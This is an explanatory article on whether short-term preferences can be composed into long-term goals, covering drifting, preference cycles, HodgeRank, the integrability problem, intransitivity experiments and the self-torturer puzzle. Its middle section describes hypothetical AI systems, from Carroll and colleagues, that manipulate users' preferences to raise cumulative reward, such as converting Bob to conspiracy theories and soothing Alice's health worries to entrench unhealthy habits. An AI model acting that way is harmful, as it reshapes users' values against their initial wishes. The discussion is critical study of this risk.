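# Extrapolating long-term goals from a person's short-term preferences

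## What would it mean to build long-term goals out of short-term preferences?

A local preference is a person's judgement between two options that differ by a small step or a short stretch of time, such as whether to work late this week or see friends. A long-term goal is a ranking of distant outcomes, or of whole lives, that could guide action over years. People find it easier to form local preferences than long-term goals, so economists, decision theorists and philosophers have asked whether enough local preferences would add up to a long-term goal. Artificial intelligence (AI) researchers now ask this too, because some of them hope to build systems that act on a person's extrapolated volition, which is what the person would want after knowing more, thinking longer and growing in ways they endorse.

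Nora, an invented example, is twenty-five. She works in an accounting office, plays the cello well enough to earn a little at weddings, and has a close circle of friends. Every Sunday she decides how to spend the coming week's evenings: staying late at the office, practising, or seeing people. None of these decisions feels large, but after fifteen years and about 780 of them, she may be a partner in the firm, a working musician, or neither. Her patience and sociability will have changed too, and nobody will ever have asked her whether she wanted to become the person she is by then.

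In *Opting*, the philosopher Ullmann-Margalit (1985) called this way of living "drifting". People who drift know they are making decisions but don't know that any of them is big. They can see which series of steps shaped their lives only in retrospect. She quotes the psychologists Irving Janis and Leon Mann, who observed that growing commitment can lock someone into a career or a marriage "without his ever having made a definite decision about it".

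### Preferences, rankings and utility functions

A preference is a person's comparison of two things, as when Nora prefers X to Y. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) distinguishes this from the claim that X is better than Y, which could be true whatever Nora thinks, and from Nora liking X, which doesn't require comparing X with anything.

A ranking puts all the options into a single order, with ties allowed. For Nora to have one, her preferences must be complete, so that for any two options she either prefers one or is indifferent between them. They must also be transitive: if she finds A at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, then she finds A at least as good as C. A utility function writes a ranking in numbers. It assigns each option a value $u$ such that

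$$u(A) > u(B) \text{ exactly when Nora prefers } A \text{ to } B.$$

Only the order of the numbers matters here. If she ranks three kinds of week, the values 3, 2 and 1 represent her ranking as well as 900, 40 and 7. Finding out how much more she likes one week than another requires more evidence, which decision theorists usually get from choices between gambles. The numbers also don't measure pleasure, which is what earlier economists meant by utility.

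Elicitation means getting preferences from a person by asking questions or observing choices. Often, those preferences don't all exist beforehand. Nora, for example, may have no view on whether a year in an orchestra is better than a year abroad with friends. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, reflection might fill such a gap in exactly one way, she might be able to fill it in several ways, or it might be impossible to fill because the options share no common measure. If she could fill it in several ways, asking her the question may help produce her answer.

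A composition is any rule that builds a long-term ranking or goal from many local preferences. A composition is a chain when each judgement starts where the previous one ended.

### Why not ask about the distant future directly?

Nora could probably say which life she wants at forty if we asked her directly, but she can hardly picture the next fifteen years, even though she can picture next Thursday in some detail. L. A. Paul, the philosopher whose work shapes much of this debate, holds that for some experiences this is impossible in principle, and that nobody can know what becoming a parent is like before becoming one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* collects the replies. Elizabeth Harman points out that someone who has looked after a much younger sibling has real evidence about parenthood. Paul answers that such a person may already have gone through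 the transformation. Amy Kind thinks the difficulty is a matter of degree, and that someone with a good imagination can work up gradually from babysitting to imagining having a child.

I find Kind's reply more interesting because it is in effect an argument for composition. If imagination works over short distances but fails over long ones, someone who wants to judge a distant life should approach it in short stages.

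Nora may also lack the concepts that the answer requires. A person who has never played in a quartet does not yet know what there is to value in one, so she cannot weigh it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a social example from Elizabeth Barnes, who argues that disabled people can readily think of themselves as brave inspirations because their culture supplies that idea, but that it does not supply the idea of a thriving person in an unconventional body. People answering a survey of life goals cannot report a goal that they have no way to formulate.

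The person who lives with a long-term choice may also want different things from the person who made it. Ullmann-Margalit reserved the word "opting" for choices that a person knows to be irrevocable and likely to change their beliefs and desires. The usual advice is to choose whatever best satisfies one's desires given one's beliefs, but opting will probably change both. At twenty-five, Nora would be choosing for an older self whose tastes she does not share and cannot predict.

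Ullmann-Margalit suggested getting around this by breaking the big step into several small, reversible ones. For example, a couple might live together before they marry. An academic with an offer from an unfamiliar country might go for a term, then for a year with the family, and only then decide about the permanent post. By that time, she remarked, the decision will probably no longer look like a case of opting. That could be because the academic has learned what life there is like, or because a year abroad has already turned them into someone who wants to stay. The strategy looks wise in the first case, but in the second the same steps look much like drifting.

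### Three kinds of composition

Suppose first that Nora sits down for one afternoon with a stack of cards. Each card shows two ways of spending a month of evenings, and she marks the one she prefers. Her tastes do not change during the afternoon, so the task is to join many comparisons by one unchanging person into a ranking. Much AI research treats human choices this way. As Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, explain, the standard methods assume that a person's choices approximately maximise some utility function, and then search for the function that best explains the choices. To allow for slips, they commonly assume that the probability of a choice $c$ follows

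$$P(c) \propto \exp\left(\beta\, \mathbb{E}[U(c)]\right),$$

where $\mathbb{E}[U(c)]$ is the expected utility of the choice and $\beta$ measures how reliably the person picks the better option. With $\beta = 1$ and two options one unit of utility apart, Nora picks the better one about 73 percent of the time. At three units apart she does so about 95 percent of the time. Her inconsistencies are therefore informative, since she slips more often when the options are close. But the inference needs every answer to come from the same $U$, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that real preferences are neither static nor complete.

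Another approach is to add up judgements made at successive dates. Each Sunday Nora scores the week she has just had, and her score for fifteen years is the total over 780 Sundays. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) call this target "real-time reward" when an AI system optimises for it, and argue that recommender systems implicitly do so when they maximise clicks over time. The appeal is that each moment is judged by the person living through it. One difficulty is time inconsistency, where what Nora plans now for a later date conflicts with what she prefers when the date comes. Another is that, even if her tastes never change, choosing the better option every week may not produce the best total, because each week also affects the weeks after it.

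*Utility Maximization and Melioration* (Herrnstein, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1993) describes a 1986 experiment that isolates this second difficulty. Seventeen people had ten minutes to press either of two keys, earning two cents per press. The wait after each press was always two seconds shorter for key 1 than for key 2, but both waits grew longer the more often the person had chosen key 1 in the last ten presses. Key 1 was always the quicker choice for the next press, but pressing key 2 every time would have earned the most. No participant did this, and all but one pressed key 1 more often than key 2. A person who pressed only key 1 would have earned 67 percent of the maximum.

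The participants had not been told how the waits worked, but this does not seem to fully explain the result. In the 1993 experiments, explicit instructions on how to earn the most only partly corrected the tendency. Herrnstein and colleagues do not think people always behave this way, since many eat little during the day to enjoy dinner more. The experiment shows only that a long run of accurate local judgements can be a poor guide to the total.

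In the remaining kind of composition, each step changes the person who judges the next. A month of practice sharpens Nora's ear and makes the cello more absorbing, while working late at the office for a month makes her care more about promotion. Carroll and colleagues model this by giving the person a "cognitive state", written $\theta$, which covers whatever affects the person's evaluations, including beliefs, emotions and preferences. An action can change $\theta$ as well as the outside world, and the person can score the same event differently in different states.

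Adding up the scores can then favor changing a person's preferences against his initial wishes. In one of their toy examples, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories, which would make him a believer. Bob initially scores the first exposure at −100, but once he is a believer he scores each later one at +100. The total is zero after two exposures and +100 after three, so over any longer period the system scores highest by converting him at once and never stopping. Yet Bob initially wanted never to see such material, even if he became a believer.

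### Cycles, order effects and drift

A cycle is a series of steps, each to an option the person prefers, that returns to its starting point, so no ranking fits all the preferences. It can occur without any change in the person. Suppose Nora cares about money, music and company, and her three kinds of week compare as follows:

| | Office | Cello | Friends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | best | middle | worst |
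| Music | worst | best | middle |
| Company | middle | worst | best |

Suppose Nora compares weeks spent at the office, playing the cello, or with friends by their money, music and company. The office pays best, and the cello brings in wedding fees, which puts it ahead of time with friends. The cello week has the most music, followed by the week with friends, some of whom play. Friends are the best company, and the office at least has colleagues. Between any two weeks, Nora prefers the one that does better on two of the three counts, so she prefers office to cello, cello to friends, and friends to office. Starting from a week with friends, she can move to the cello, then to the office, then back to her friends, and regard every move as an improvement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has a similar case with three boxes of Christmas ornaments, each of which wins one comparison because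 of a single prettier ball.

An order effect is a difference in the final result caused only by the order of the questions, experiences or steps. Nora's cycle produces one if she compares two of the weeks and then compares the winner with the third, because the week left until last always wins. If she starts with the office and cello weeks, the office wins and then loses to friends. If she starts with cello and friends, cello wins and then loses to the office. If she starts with friends and the office, friends wins and then loses to cello. The person who writes the questionnaire therefore determines the result, even though Nora answers every question honestly and her tastes stay fixed.

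Order can also matter because the first person someone talks to may shape their view. The essay *Humans are not agents* describes someone who does not want to live past a hundred but who, every year, will want to live one year more. This person has no settled view on which wish should prevail, and will soon meet one of two philosophers, one who recommends following long-term preferences and one who recommends following short-term ones. The person will permanently adopt the view of whichever philosopher they meet first. Nora might similarly have a long talk about her evenings, either with a senior partner at the firm or with her old cello teacher. An assistant that manages her diary cannot defer to her view on the matter, because the appointment it chooses determines what that view will be.

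Drift is gradual change in which a person accepts each step but ends up somewhere they would have rejected at the start. Nora at twenty-five would be appalled by a life with no music and few friends. During a busy month, she stays late at the office one extra evening, for a good reason. Her friends begin to make plans without her, and her evenings with them become a little less enjoyable, so she gives up less the next time she stays late. Herrnstein and colleagues describe this pattern in the workaholic, for whom overwork makes time with family and friends less enjoyable and so makes work relatively more attractive. Herrnstein and Prelec (1991), in *Melioration*, observe that people's complaints about their own choices cluster around decisions like these, which are spread over time, such as how much to work, exercise, save or eat.

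The definition of a failure of composition must require that the person would have rejected the outcome at the start. People who drift, in Ullmann-Margalit's sense, may end up somewhere they would have been glad to go. People also fall in love through a smile, a coffee and a dinner, none of which transforms them, and few would call a happy thirty-year marriage a failure of composition just because neither partner planned it.

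### What would count as success?

A composition should at least have a consistent result, meaning that some ranking fits the local judgements. Nora's cycle fails this test. A the second test is whether a different order of questions or experiences would have led to the same result. Both tests concern the structure of the process, and a process can pass them while doing the person nothing but harm. For example, a drug could be so addictive that everyone who starts on it, by whatever route, ends up ranking the next dose above everything else. That ranking is consistent, and every path leads to it.

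A third test is therefore endorsement, meaning that the person approves of the change or the outcome on reflection. It matters a great deal when they give that approval. Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar who works on "nudges" (ways of steering choices without removing options), has long held that nudges should leave people better off by their own judgement. Sunstein (2017), in *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves*, concedes that this could mean their judgement before the nudge or after it. In one of his examples, Mary is automatically enrolled in a cheap health plan with limited coverage and prefers it, but she would have preferred an expensive plan with generous coverage if she had been enrolled in that instead. Requiring her approval afterwards rules out plans she would dislike once she had them, but it cannot settle which of these two is better for her. Sunstein thinks that settling this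 requires inquiring into her welfare directly or looking at what informed people pick when they choose actively. Paul and Sunstein (2025), in *As Judged by Themselves*, find the same problem in life-changing decisions, where people might be happy either way.

Worse, a process can produce the approval that a person gives at the end of it. Carroll and colleagues imagine Alice, who asks an AI assistant to help her eat well. Because it is trained to maximise her future satisfaction, it instead soothes her worries about health and supports her unhealthy habits. She ends up truly satisfied, though she would have been horrified by this outcome when she made the request. Requiring her approval at the start would protect her, but the same rule would harm Charlie, another of their invented users, who begins by endorsing unhealthy patterns of thought. A therapy chatbot that serves his initial preferences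 will encourage those patterns, even if he would otherwise have come to question them.

One could require the person's approval both before and after the change. Carroll and colleagues go further with a condition they call unambiguous desirability, which requires every version of the person that could come about to rate the system's behaviour at least as highly as its doing nothing. But in Bob's case only doing nothing meets this condition, and Nora could easily be in the same position. Suppose the partner she might become thinks the cellist's life worse than the one Nora has now, and the cellist thinks the same of the partner's. Any plan that leads to either life then fails, so the system has to leave her week as it is.

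## When do small preferences add up to one consistent ranking?

Nora's preferences among office, cello and friends weeks ran in a circle even though her tastes never changed. An exact test can show whether a person's small preferences avoid such circles. To apply it, we need to know which of two options the person prefers and how strongly, for example in points. Nora's tastes stay fixed in everything that follows, because tastes that change from step to step can also create circles.

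### Adding up preferences around a loop

Suppose Nora is choosing between three plans for August: overtime at the office (A), a chamber music course (B) and a walking holiday with friends (C). She prefers B to A by 2 points and C to B by 3. If these preferences added up, she would prefer C to A by 5 points, but when she compares those two directly, she prefers C by only 2.

Going from A to B to C gains her 5 points, and going directly from C back to A loses her 2, so she returns to her original plan apparently 3 points better off. No fixed scores for the three plans could produce this, because the changes in score would add up to zero when she returned to A.

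To put this generally, write $X_{ij}$ for the strength with which she prefers option $j$ to option $i$, with a minus sign if she prefers $i$. A utility function $u$ fits her answers if

$$X_{ij} = u(j) - u(i) \text{ for every pair she compared.}$$

Such a function exists exactly when her strengths sum to zero around every loop of comparisons. If the function exists, the sums are zero because the scores cancel. Conversely, if every loop sums to zero, we can build the function by giving one option a score of 0 and scoring every other option by adding up the strengths along a path to it. Every path to an option gives the same score, because going out by one path and back by another makes a loop, which sums to zero.

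This is a stricter test than transitivity. Nora's August preferences are transitive, since she prefers C to B and B to A, but the sizes of those preferences are inconsistent with each other. The sizes matter when building a long-term goal, because weighing many small gains against one large loss requires adding them up.

*Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory* (Jiang, Lim and colleagues, 2008) compares the problem to currency trading. If a trader can turn pounds into euros, euros into dollars and dollars back into pounds at a profit, no list of prices fits the exchange rates. Taking logarithms turns the product of the three rates into a sum around the loop, so finding consistent prices is the same problem as finding consistent scores.

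### Separating the rankable part from the circular part

Real answers will almost never sum to exactly zero, so the practical question is how far they miss. Jiang and colleagues look for the scores that come closest to the answers, by minimising

$$\sum w_{ij}\left(u(j) - u(i) - X_{ij}\right)^2,$$

where the weight $w_{ij}$ counts how often the person compared the pair. With a single loop and equal weights, the solution spreads the loop sum evenly over the links. Nora's loop sum is 3 and she has three links, so each one moves by 1 point:

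| Comparison | Nora's answer | Best-fitting gap | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| B over A | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| C over B | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| C over A | 2 | 3 | −1 |
| Sum of squares | 17 | 14 | 3 |

The fitted gaps of 1, 2 and 3 are consistent because 1 + 2 = 3. The leftovers run around the loop in one direction and don't show which plan is best. The squares in the bottom row add up (14 + 3 = 17), so 3/17 of the squared strength, or about 18 percent, is circular. If Nora had given 1 point to each preference in her office, cello and friends cycle, the best-fitting gaps would all be zero and her answers would be entirely circular.

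The method is called HodgeRank, after a branch of geometry. It works for any number of options and needs only ordinary least-squares regression, even when the person has compared only some of the pairs. Jiang and colleagues argue that a ranking alone is incomplete and should be reported with the size of the circular part as a "certificate of reliability". They also point out that circular preferences, like Nora's, need not be errors.

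It also matters where the circularity occurs. In one of their examples, a group of gourmets might have no consistent order among hamburgers, hot dogs and pizzas, and none among caviar, foie gras and truffles, while nearly all of them prefer anything in the luxury group to anything in the other. The gourmets' ranking is then reliable between the two groups but not within them. This would help someone building a long-term goal from Nora's preferences, who may not care much whether she can rank two similar weeks as long as she can rank two very different lives.

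If a person has compared every pair of options and every triangle of comparisons sums to zero, then every longer loop does too. When some comparisons are missing, a longer loop can be inconsistent even if every triangle is consistent. Jiang and colleagues draw a case with six options where this happens in the loop through all six. If Nora's answers had this pattern, someone who checked only the triangles would miss the inconsistency.

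A chain of comparisons is an even weaker test of consistency, because it contains no loops. If Nora compares only A with B, B with C and C with D, some set of scores will fit her answers perfectly, whatever they are. Only a further comparison that closes the loop, such as A with D, could expose an inconsistency.

### The economists' version

Economists met this problem a century earlier, in a form with infinitely small steps. Vilfredo Pareto wanted to derive a person's total utility from the rates at which the person would trade a little of one good for a little of another. In a 1906 review of Pareto's *Manuale*, the mathematician Vito Volterra pointed out that Pareto had assumed these local trade-offs could be combined into a utility function for any number of goods. This is true for two goods but can fail when there are three or more.

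Pareto conceded the point within months and worked out a theory for cases in which a person's satisfaction depends on the order in which they consume things. His reply contained a mistaken proof, in which he tacitly assumed that the order made no difference.

The question became known as the integrability problem, which Samuelson (1950) examined in *The problem of integrability in utility theory*. Lecture notes by Border (2016), *The "Integrability Problem"*, give a modern version that starts from what a person buys at each set of prices and income. To recover the person's utility function, one first has to check that a differential equation has a solution, then solve it.

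With two goods, the small changes that leave Nora indifferent trace a single curve, so she can return to where she started only by going back along it. With three goods, she can make a small change in any direction within a plane at each point and remain indifferent, so she can leave by one route and come back by another.

Suppose the three goods are access to a practice room ($x$), cello lessons ($y$) and money ($z$), and that Nora judges each small change by the rule

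$$\text{value} = dz + x\,dy.$$

An extra lesson is worth $x$ units of money to her, where $x$ is her level of access to a room, from 0 (no room) to 1 (full access). She places no value on a change in access itself. She starts with one lesson, no room and five units of money.

| Step | Room $x$ | Lessons $y$ | Money $z$ | Value of the step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 1 | 5 | |
| Gives up the lesson | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
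| Gains the room | 1 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Buys the lesson back for one unit | 1 | 1 | 4 | −1 + 1 = 0 |
| Gives up the room | 0 | 1 | 4 | 0 |

She is indifferent to every step, yet she ends up with what she started with, minus one unit of money. By the same rule, she would have refused to give up that unit if someone had asked for it outright. If she took the steps in reverse, she would gain a unit.

The problem is in the last step, where giving up the room makes her lesson worthless but her rule puts no value on changes in $x$. If her utility were $z + xy$, she would value a small change at $dz + x\,dy + y\,dx$, and the extra term $y\,dx$ would make her refuse to give up the room while she held a lesson.

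For a general rule $P\,dx + Q\,dy + R\,dz$ with smoothly varying coefficients, the local trade-offs join up into a utility function only if

$$P\left(\frac{\partial R}{\partial y} - \frac{\partial Q}{\partial z}\right) + Q\left(\frac{\partial P}{\partial z} - \frac{\partial R}{\partial x}\right) + R\left(\frac{\partial Q}{\partial x} - \frac{\partial P}{\partial y}\right) = 0.$$

Nora's rule has $P = 0$, $Q = x$ and $R = 1$, so the left side equals 1. With only two goods, the left side is always 0, which is why Pareto's assumption looked safe. This condition is looser than the loop test for points because it requires only that her indifferent steps fit together, and the size of a point can vary from place to place.

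Economists often use losses like Nora's to argue that circular preferences are irrational. In this "money pump" argument (summarised in Birnbaum and Schmidt, 2010), someone with circular preferences would pay a little for each swap and could go on paying forever. If Nora would pay £5 for each of the three swaps in her cycle, a trader could bring her back to where she started, £15 poorer. Most theorists, though not all, conclude that violating transitivity is irrational.

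Nora would probably notice the loop after going round it once or twice and refuse to trade, which weakens the money pump as a prediction about people. But an automatic procedure that moves to whatever she prefers to her present situation will keep going round unless its designers add a check for loops.

### How errors build up along a chain

Even if Nora has a consistent ranking, she will make mistakes in reporting it. Suppose she judges a chain of $n$ links, each with an independent random error of typical size (standard deviation) $s$. The variances of independent errors add, so the total variance is $ns^2$ and the typical error in the total is $s\sqrt{n}$. Suppose every judgement is also off by $b$ in the same direction, perhaps because a salary is easier to picture than an evening of music. Those errors add up to $nb$.

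With $s = 1$ point and $b = 0.1$, the bias is hard to detect in any single answer. After 100 links, the bias and the typical random error are both 10 points. After 780 links, one for each Sunday of Nora's fifteen years, the bias is 78 points and the random error is about 28. Asking every question several times and averaging the answers would reduce the random error but not the bias.

This puts a condition on Amy Kind's suggestion that people can imagine a distant life by working up to it in stages. Splitting a big jump into more stages helps only if each judgement improves enough to offset the larger number of judgements. With $n$ stages, the random error per stage has to fall faster than $1/\sqrt{n}$, and the bias per stage faster than $1/n$.

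Even a few poor direct comparisons between distant points help a lot. Suppose Nora also compares the two ends of her 780-link chain directly, with no bias but a typical error of 20 points, twenty times the error at a single link. Weighting the chain estimate and the direct estimate by their precision reduces the random error from 28 points to about 16, and the bias from 78 to about 26.

The direct comparison also lets us check the two estimates against each other. If neither were biased, they would typically differ by about 34 points, so a difference of 78 would be reason to suspect that at least one is biased. It would not show which one. Nora may be bad at picturing life at forty, which could bias her direct answer.

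### Do people have circular preferences?

In *Intransitivity of Preferences*, Tversky (1969) tried to produce cycles by giving people choices with differences small enough to ignore. The first of his five gambles offered a 7 in 24 chance of winning five dollars. Each gamble after that raised the chance by 1 in 24 and lowered the prize by 25 cents, so the last offered an 11 in 24 chance of four dollars. The cards stated the prize as a number but showed the chance only as the black part of a disc. Tversky expected some people to choose the bigger prize when comparing neighbouring gambles, whose chances looked about the same, but the better chance when comparing the first gamble with the last.

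He screened 18 Harvard undergraduates and kept the eight who showed signs of this pattern. Over five weekly sessions, each chose between every pair of gambles 20 times. One participant chose the first gamble over the second 75 percent of the time, the second over the third 85 percent, the third over the fourth 80 percent and the fourth over the fifth 85 percent. But the same participant chose the fifth over the first 85 percent of the time.

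To allow for wavering, Tversky tested weak stochastic transitivity, the condition that someone who chooses X over Y more than half the time, and Y over Z more than half the time, also chooses X over Z more than half the time. He rejected it for five of the eight people. In a second experiment, 15 students, again selected from a larger group, chose between college applicants with different scores for intellectual ability, emotional stability and social skill. About 31 percent of their triples of choices were intransitive, compared with the 20 percent he would have expected if their preferences were transitive but wavering. None of the students had noticed that their choices were intransitive, and a few denied it so firmly that they asked to see his records.

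Tversky also proved that these cycles have a fairly general cause. Suppose people compare options one attribute at a time and then add up the advantages and disadvantages. With three or more attributes, their preferences are sure to be transitive only if the weight they give each difference is proportional to its size. Nora's habit of counting wins on money, music and company breaks this condition because it gives a narrow win as much weight as a wide one. Ignoring small differences also breaks it, as in the philosopher Warren Quinn's puzzle of the self-torturer, who keeps accepting money for increases in pain too small to feel.

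Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, object that Tversky's test confuses circular preferences with changeable ones. They imagine an academic adviser who always meets a student at whichever of two places is nearer to where she has just taught. She teaches on Mondays, Wednesdays and Fridays, in a different building each day. On any given day she has a consistent ranking of the alumni center, the library and the coffee shop. Over the term, however, she chooses the center over the library, the library over the coffee shop, and the coffee shop over the center, two-thirds of the time in each case.

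If a person has some transitive ranking at every moment, but not always the same one, then the choice probabilities must satisfy

$$P(x \text{ over } y) + P(y \text{ over } z) - P(x \text{ over } z) \le 1.$$

The adviser's rates give exactly 1, so she passes. The participant with the five-preference cycle nearly passes a similar test. No single ranking can contain all five preferences, so for someone who moves between rankings, the five rates can total at most 4. This participant's rates total 4.10. When Regenwetter and colleagues tested all the inequalities together, they found that chance could easily explain this participant's departures from them ($p = 0.34$). Only one of Tversky's eight participants broke the inequalities by a statistically significant margin.

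They found the same in other data. Of 107 data sets that pooled choices across people, four showed significant violations, about as many as chance would produce. They also repeated Tversky's experiment with 18 unscreened students, adding a second set of cash gambles and a set with prizes such as movie rentals. Only one student violated the inequalities significantly, and did so with both sets of cash gambles but not with the non-cash prizes.

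This is strong evidence that clearly circular preferences are uncommon at any given moment, but it is weaker evidence that small preferences add up to one consistent ranking over time. Someone who collected the adviser's choices over a whole term and went by the majority would still get circular preferences. To avoid this, they would have to know which building she had been teaching in.

Later researchers have found cycles with more cleverly designed tests. In *Predictably intransitive preferences*, Butler and Pogrebna (2018) used a probability paradox to design lotteries in which A will probably pay more than B, B more than C, and C more than A. Cycles can be the most common pattern in people's preferences over these lotteries. But Birnbaum (2010) found that few people follow the kind of rule on which Tversky based his gambles.

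*Identifying Nontransitive Preferences* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani, 2023) uses response times to test whether cycles, such as choosing A over B, B over C and C over A, come from near-indifference. People tend to choose slowly and erratically when they are nearly indifferent, so cycles that arose this way should include at least one slow choice. In two existing data sets, 54 and 90 percent of the average participant's violations of weak stochastic transitivity consisted entirely of choices faster than that person's median.

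Speed alone would not rule out someone like the adviser, who could choose quickly every day. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues therefore derived a stricter condition on choice rates and response times that no combination of transitive preferences and noise could meet, even if the person's ranking varied. A substantial share of the violations still met it. Their conclusion depends on harder choices taking longer, for which psychologists have a great deal of evidence.

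The cycles they found most often came from chains of small trade-offs. People repeatedly accepted a slightly smaller prize for a slightly better chance of winning, then accepted a much worse chance for a much bigger prize, which brought them back to the start. Tversky's participants cycled in the opposite direction, but in both cases the small trades together contradicted what people chose when they compared the first and last options directly. That contradiction makes these cycles the worst kind for inferring long-range preferences from chains of local ones.

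### Do people regard their cycles as mistakes?

If people would correct their cycles once they saw them, a composition could simply point them out. Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, tested this with 110 people, mostly students. They first described rules such as transitivity, using coloured circles to stand for lotteries, and asked participants whether they wanted each rule to choose for them or preferred to choose themselves. Participants then made real choices between lotteries. Whenever these broke a rule a participant had accepted, the experimenters pointed out the conflict, and the participant could change the choices, drop the rule, do both or do neither.

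Most participants (83 percent) accepted transitivity, while only 11 percent accepted the opposite rule. Yet 43 percent of those who accepted transitivity then broke it. Participants resolved 66 percent of these 41 violations by changing their choices and 5 percent by dropping the rule. They left 17 percent alone, and in the remaining 12 percent they mostly made changes that did not remove the conflict. Across all six rules, they corrected their choices less often, in 47 percent of violations.

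Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalysed these data to test, for each of the six standard rules, whether people were more willing to change their choices to fit the rule than to fit its opposite. They found good evidence of this for only two rules, transitivity and the independence of irrelevant alternatives, under which someone who picks an option from three should still pick it after one of the others is removed. Their own experiment, with 451 people, confirmed the result for independence, though with smaller effects. They did not retest transitivity, so that finding still rests on a few dozen violations in one laboratory.

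Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, suspected that the original design made the rules look too attractive. They left out the silly opposite rules and displayed the lotteries so that people could see what they would have won with the other choice. This display gives people who want to avoid regret a reason to break transitivity, because how much regret an option could bring depends on what they turn down to get it. The researchers let everyone revise their choices, including people who had never accepted the rule.

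In a study by Herweg and colleagues, 68 percent of the 237 participants initially accepted transitivity and 28 percent broke it at least once. The study counted a violation as a mistake if the person ended up accepting the rule and following it, and as intentional if the person ended up rejecting the rule and still breaking it. Intentional violations significantly outnumbered mistakes. This can be reconciled with Nielsen and Rehbeck's results, because they offered revisions only to people who had accepted the rule. People who want their preferences to be transitive often revise inconsistent choices, but some people do not want this, especially when they can see a reason for the cycle.

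Someone who does want to repair a cycle still has to decide where to break it. Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020), in *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, propose treating people's reconsidered choices as a better guide to their preferences than their original ones. But if Nora reconsiders her three preferences among office, cello and friends, she can make them consistent by reversing any one of them, and the one she reverses determines which option ranks first.

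## Can a series of sensible steps lead to an outcome the person rejects?

Going round Nora's three-link cycle of office, cello and friends would take some of her time and perhaps cost her a few trading fees. *The puzzle of the self-torturer* (Quinn, 1990) describes a cycle of about a thousand links that puts the person in agony along the way.

Quinn describes a man he calls the self-torturer, who wears a device that passes electric current through his body. Its dial runs from 0 (off) to 1000, and he cannot feel any difference between neighbouring settings. At the start of each week he may try as many settings as he likes, after which the dial returns to where it was. He then either leaves it there or moves it up by one, which earns him $10,000. He can never move it down.

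Every week he has the same good reason to go on, since he will be $10,000 richer and feel no worse. But settings that are far apart do feel different, and if he keeps going, he will reach settings so painful that he would gladly give back everything he has earned, up to $10 million, to return to 0. Quinn thought most people resemble this man in some way, for instance because they like to eat but also care how they look. White (2017) describes having the same trouble with a doughnut shop, because every time White walks past, that day's doughnut has a definite upside and almost no downside.

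Tenenbaum and Raffman (2012), in *Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer*, derive the puzzle from three claims:

1. If he faced any single step by itself, he would take the money.
2. He prefers setting 0 with no money to some high setting with all the money.
3. None of these preferences is irrational, either alone or together.

The first two claims produce a cycle, because he prefers 1 to 0, 2 to 1 and so on up to 1000, but prefers 0 to 1000. No ranking fits these preferences, so the third claim conflicts with the standard theory of rational choice. As Voorhoeve and Binmore (2005) point out in *Transitivity, the Sorites Paradox, and Similarity-Based Decision-Making*, a standard theorist would tell him to reconsider his preferences, not to keep turning the dial. But the cycle contains 1,001 preferences, and each of them looks fine.

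### Must some single step make him feel worse?

Arntzenius and McCarthy (1997), in *Self torture and group beneficence*, think Quinn is wrong that every step is worth taking. Suppose the man tries the settings many times in different orders, and each time describes what he feels as "not painful", "slightly painful" and so on. At 0 he always says "not painful", and at 1000 he never does, so the frequencies must change between some pair of neighbouring settings. For example, he might call one setting "slightly painful" 96.3 percent of the time and "moderately painful" 3.7 percent, while for the next setting the figures are 96 and 4 percent. He should then expect a little more pain at the higher setting, and at some point the extra pain will not be worth $10,000.

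Voorhoeve and Binmore compare him to a meter that shows only whole kilovolts. Most small increases in voltage leave the display unchanged, but if they continue, one of them will change the 0 to a 1. A person's ability to notice differences can likewise be limited even if steps of every size sometimes make a noticeable difference.

However, he would need about 33,000 descriptions of each setting to tell 3.7 percent from 4 percent with reasonable confidence (a gap of two standard errors), while a single description would be enough to tell setting 0 from setting 1000.

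Voorhoeve and Binmore also explain how two settings could seem identical to a person who compares them only with each other. Suppose that when he goes straight from 0 to 750, he calls the feeling "great pain" 51 percent of the time and "very great pain" 49 percent, and that these percentages are reversed when he goes straight from 0 to 751. When he goes back and forth between the two settings, what he has just felt affects what he feels next, and he uses each description half the time for both. Comparing each setting with 0 therefore reveals a difference that comparing them directly does not.

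Some invented numbers show how much information this can lose. Suppose each notch adds 0.1 units of pain and he can feel only differences of 1 unit or more. He will report no difference between any two neighbouring settings, so his thousand answers add up to zero pain, when the true total is 100 units. If he compares his current setting with setting 0, he notices the pain from setting 10 onwards. Suppose also that $k$ payments are worth $2\sqrt{k}$ units to him, so each payment adds less value than the one before.

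| Setting | Worth of the money | Pain | True net worth | Net worth according to neighbour comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 | 20 | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| 400 | 40 | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| 1000 | 63 | 100 | −37 | 63 |

He is best off at setting 100. At 400 he is only as well off as when he started, and he ends up 37 units worse off. Setting 1000 looks best if he compares only neighbouring settings. Asking the questions again would not help, because every answer is wrong in the same direction.

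Tenenbaum and Raffman doubt that any of this solves Quinn's puzzle. Someone who cares only about how he feels now may not care that he would have described that feeling differently on other occasions. More seriously, the puzzle arises even when each step is noticeable. Most people would accept a slight but noticeable increase in pain for a large enough sum, but would refuse any amount of money for a life of agony.

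Tenenbaum and Raffman also describe a smoker for whom every cigarette carries the same small, independent chance of causing cancer. At an invented risk of 1 in 100,000 per cigarette, someone who smokes 20 a day for 40 years has about a 95 percent chance of getting it. Many smokers think the next cigarette is worth the risk but a lifetime of smoking is not. If the pleasure is always the same, though, every choice is identical, so the standard theory seems to imply that a person with stable preferences must either always smoke or never smoke. They find this implausible, since someone who smokes a few cigarettes and then quits seems reasonable.

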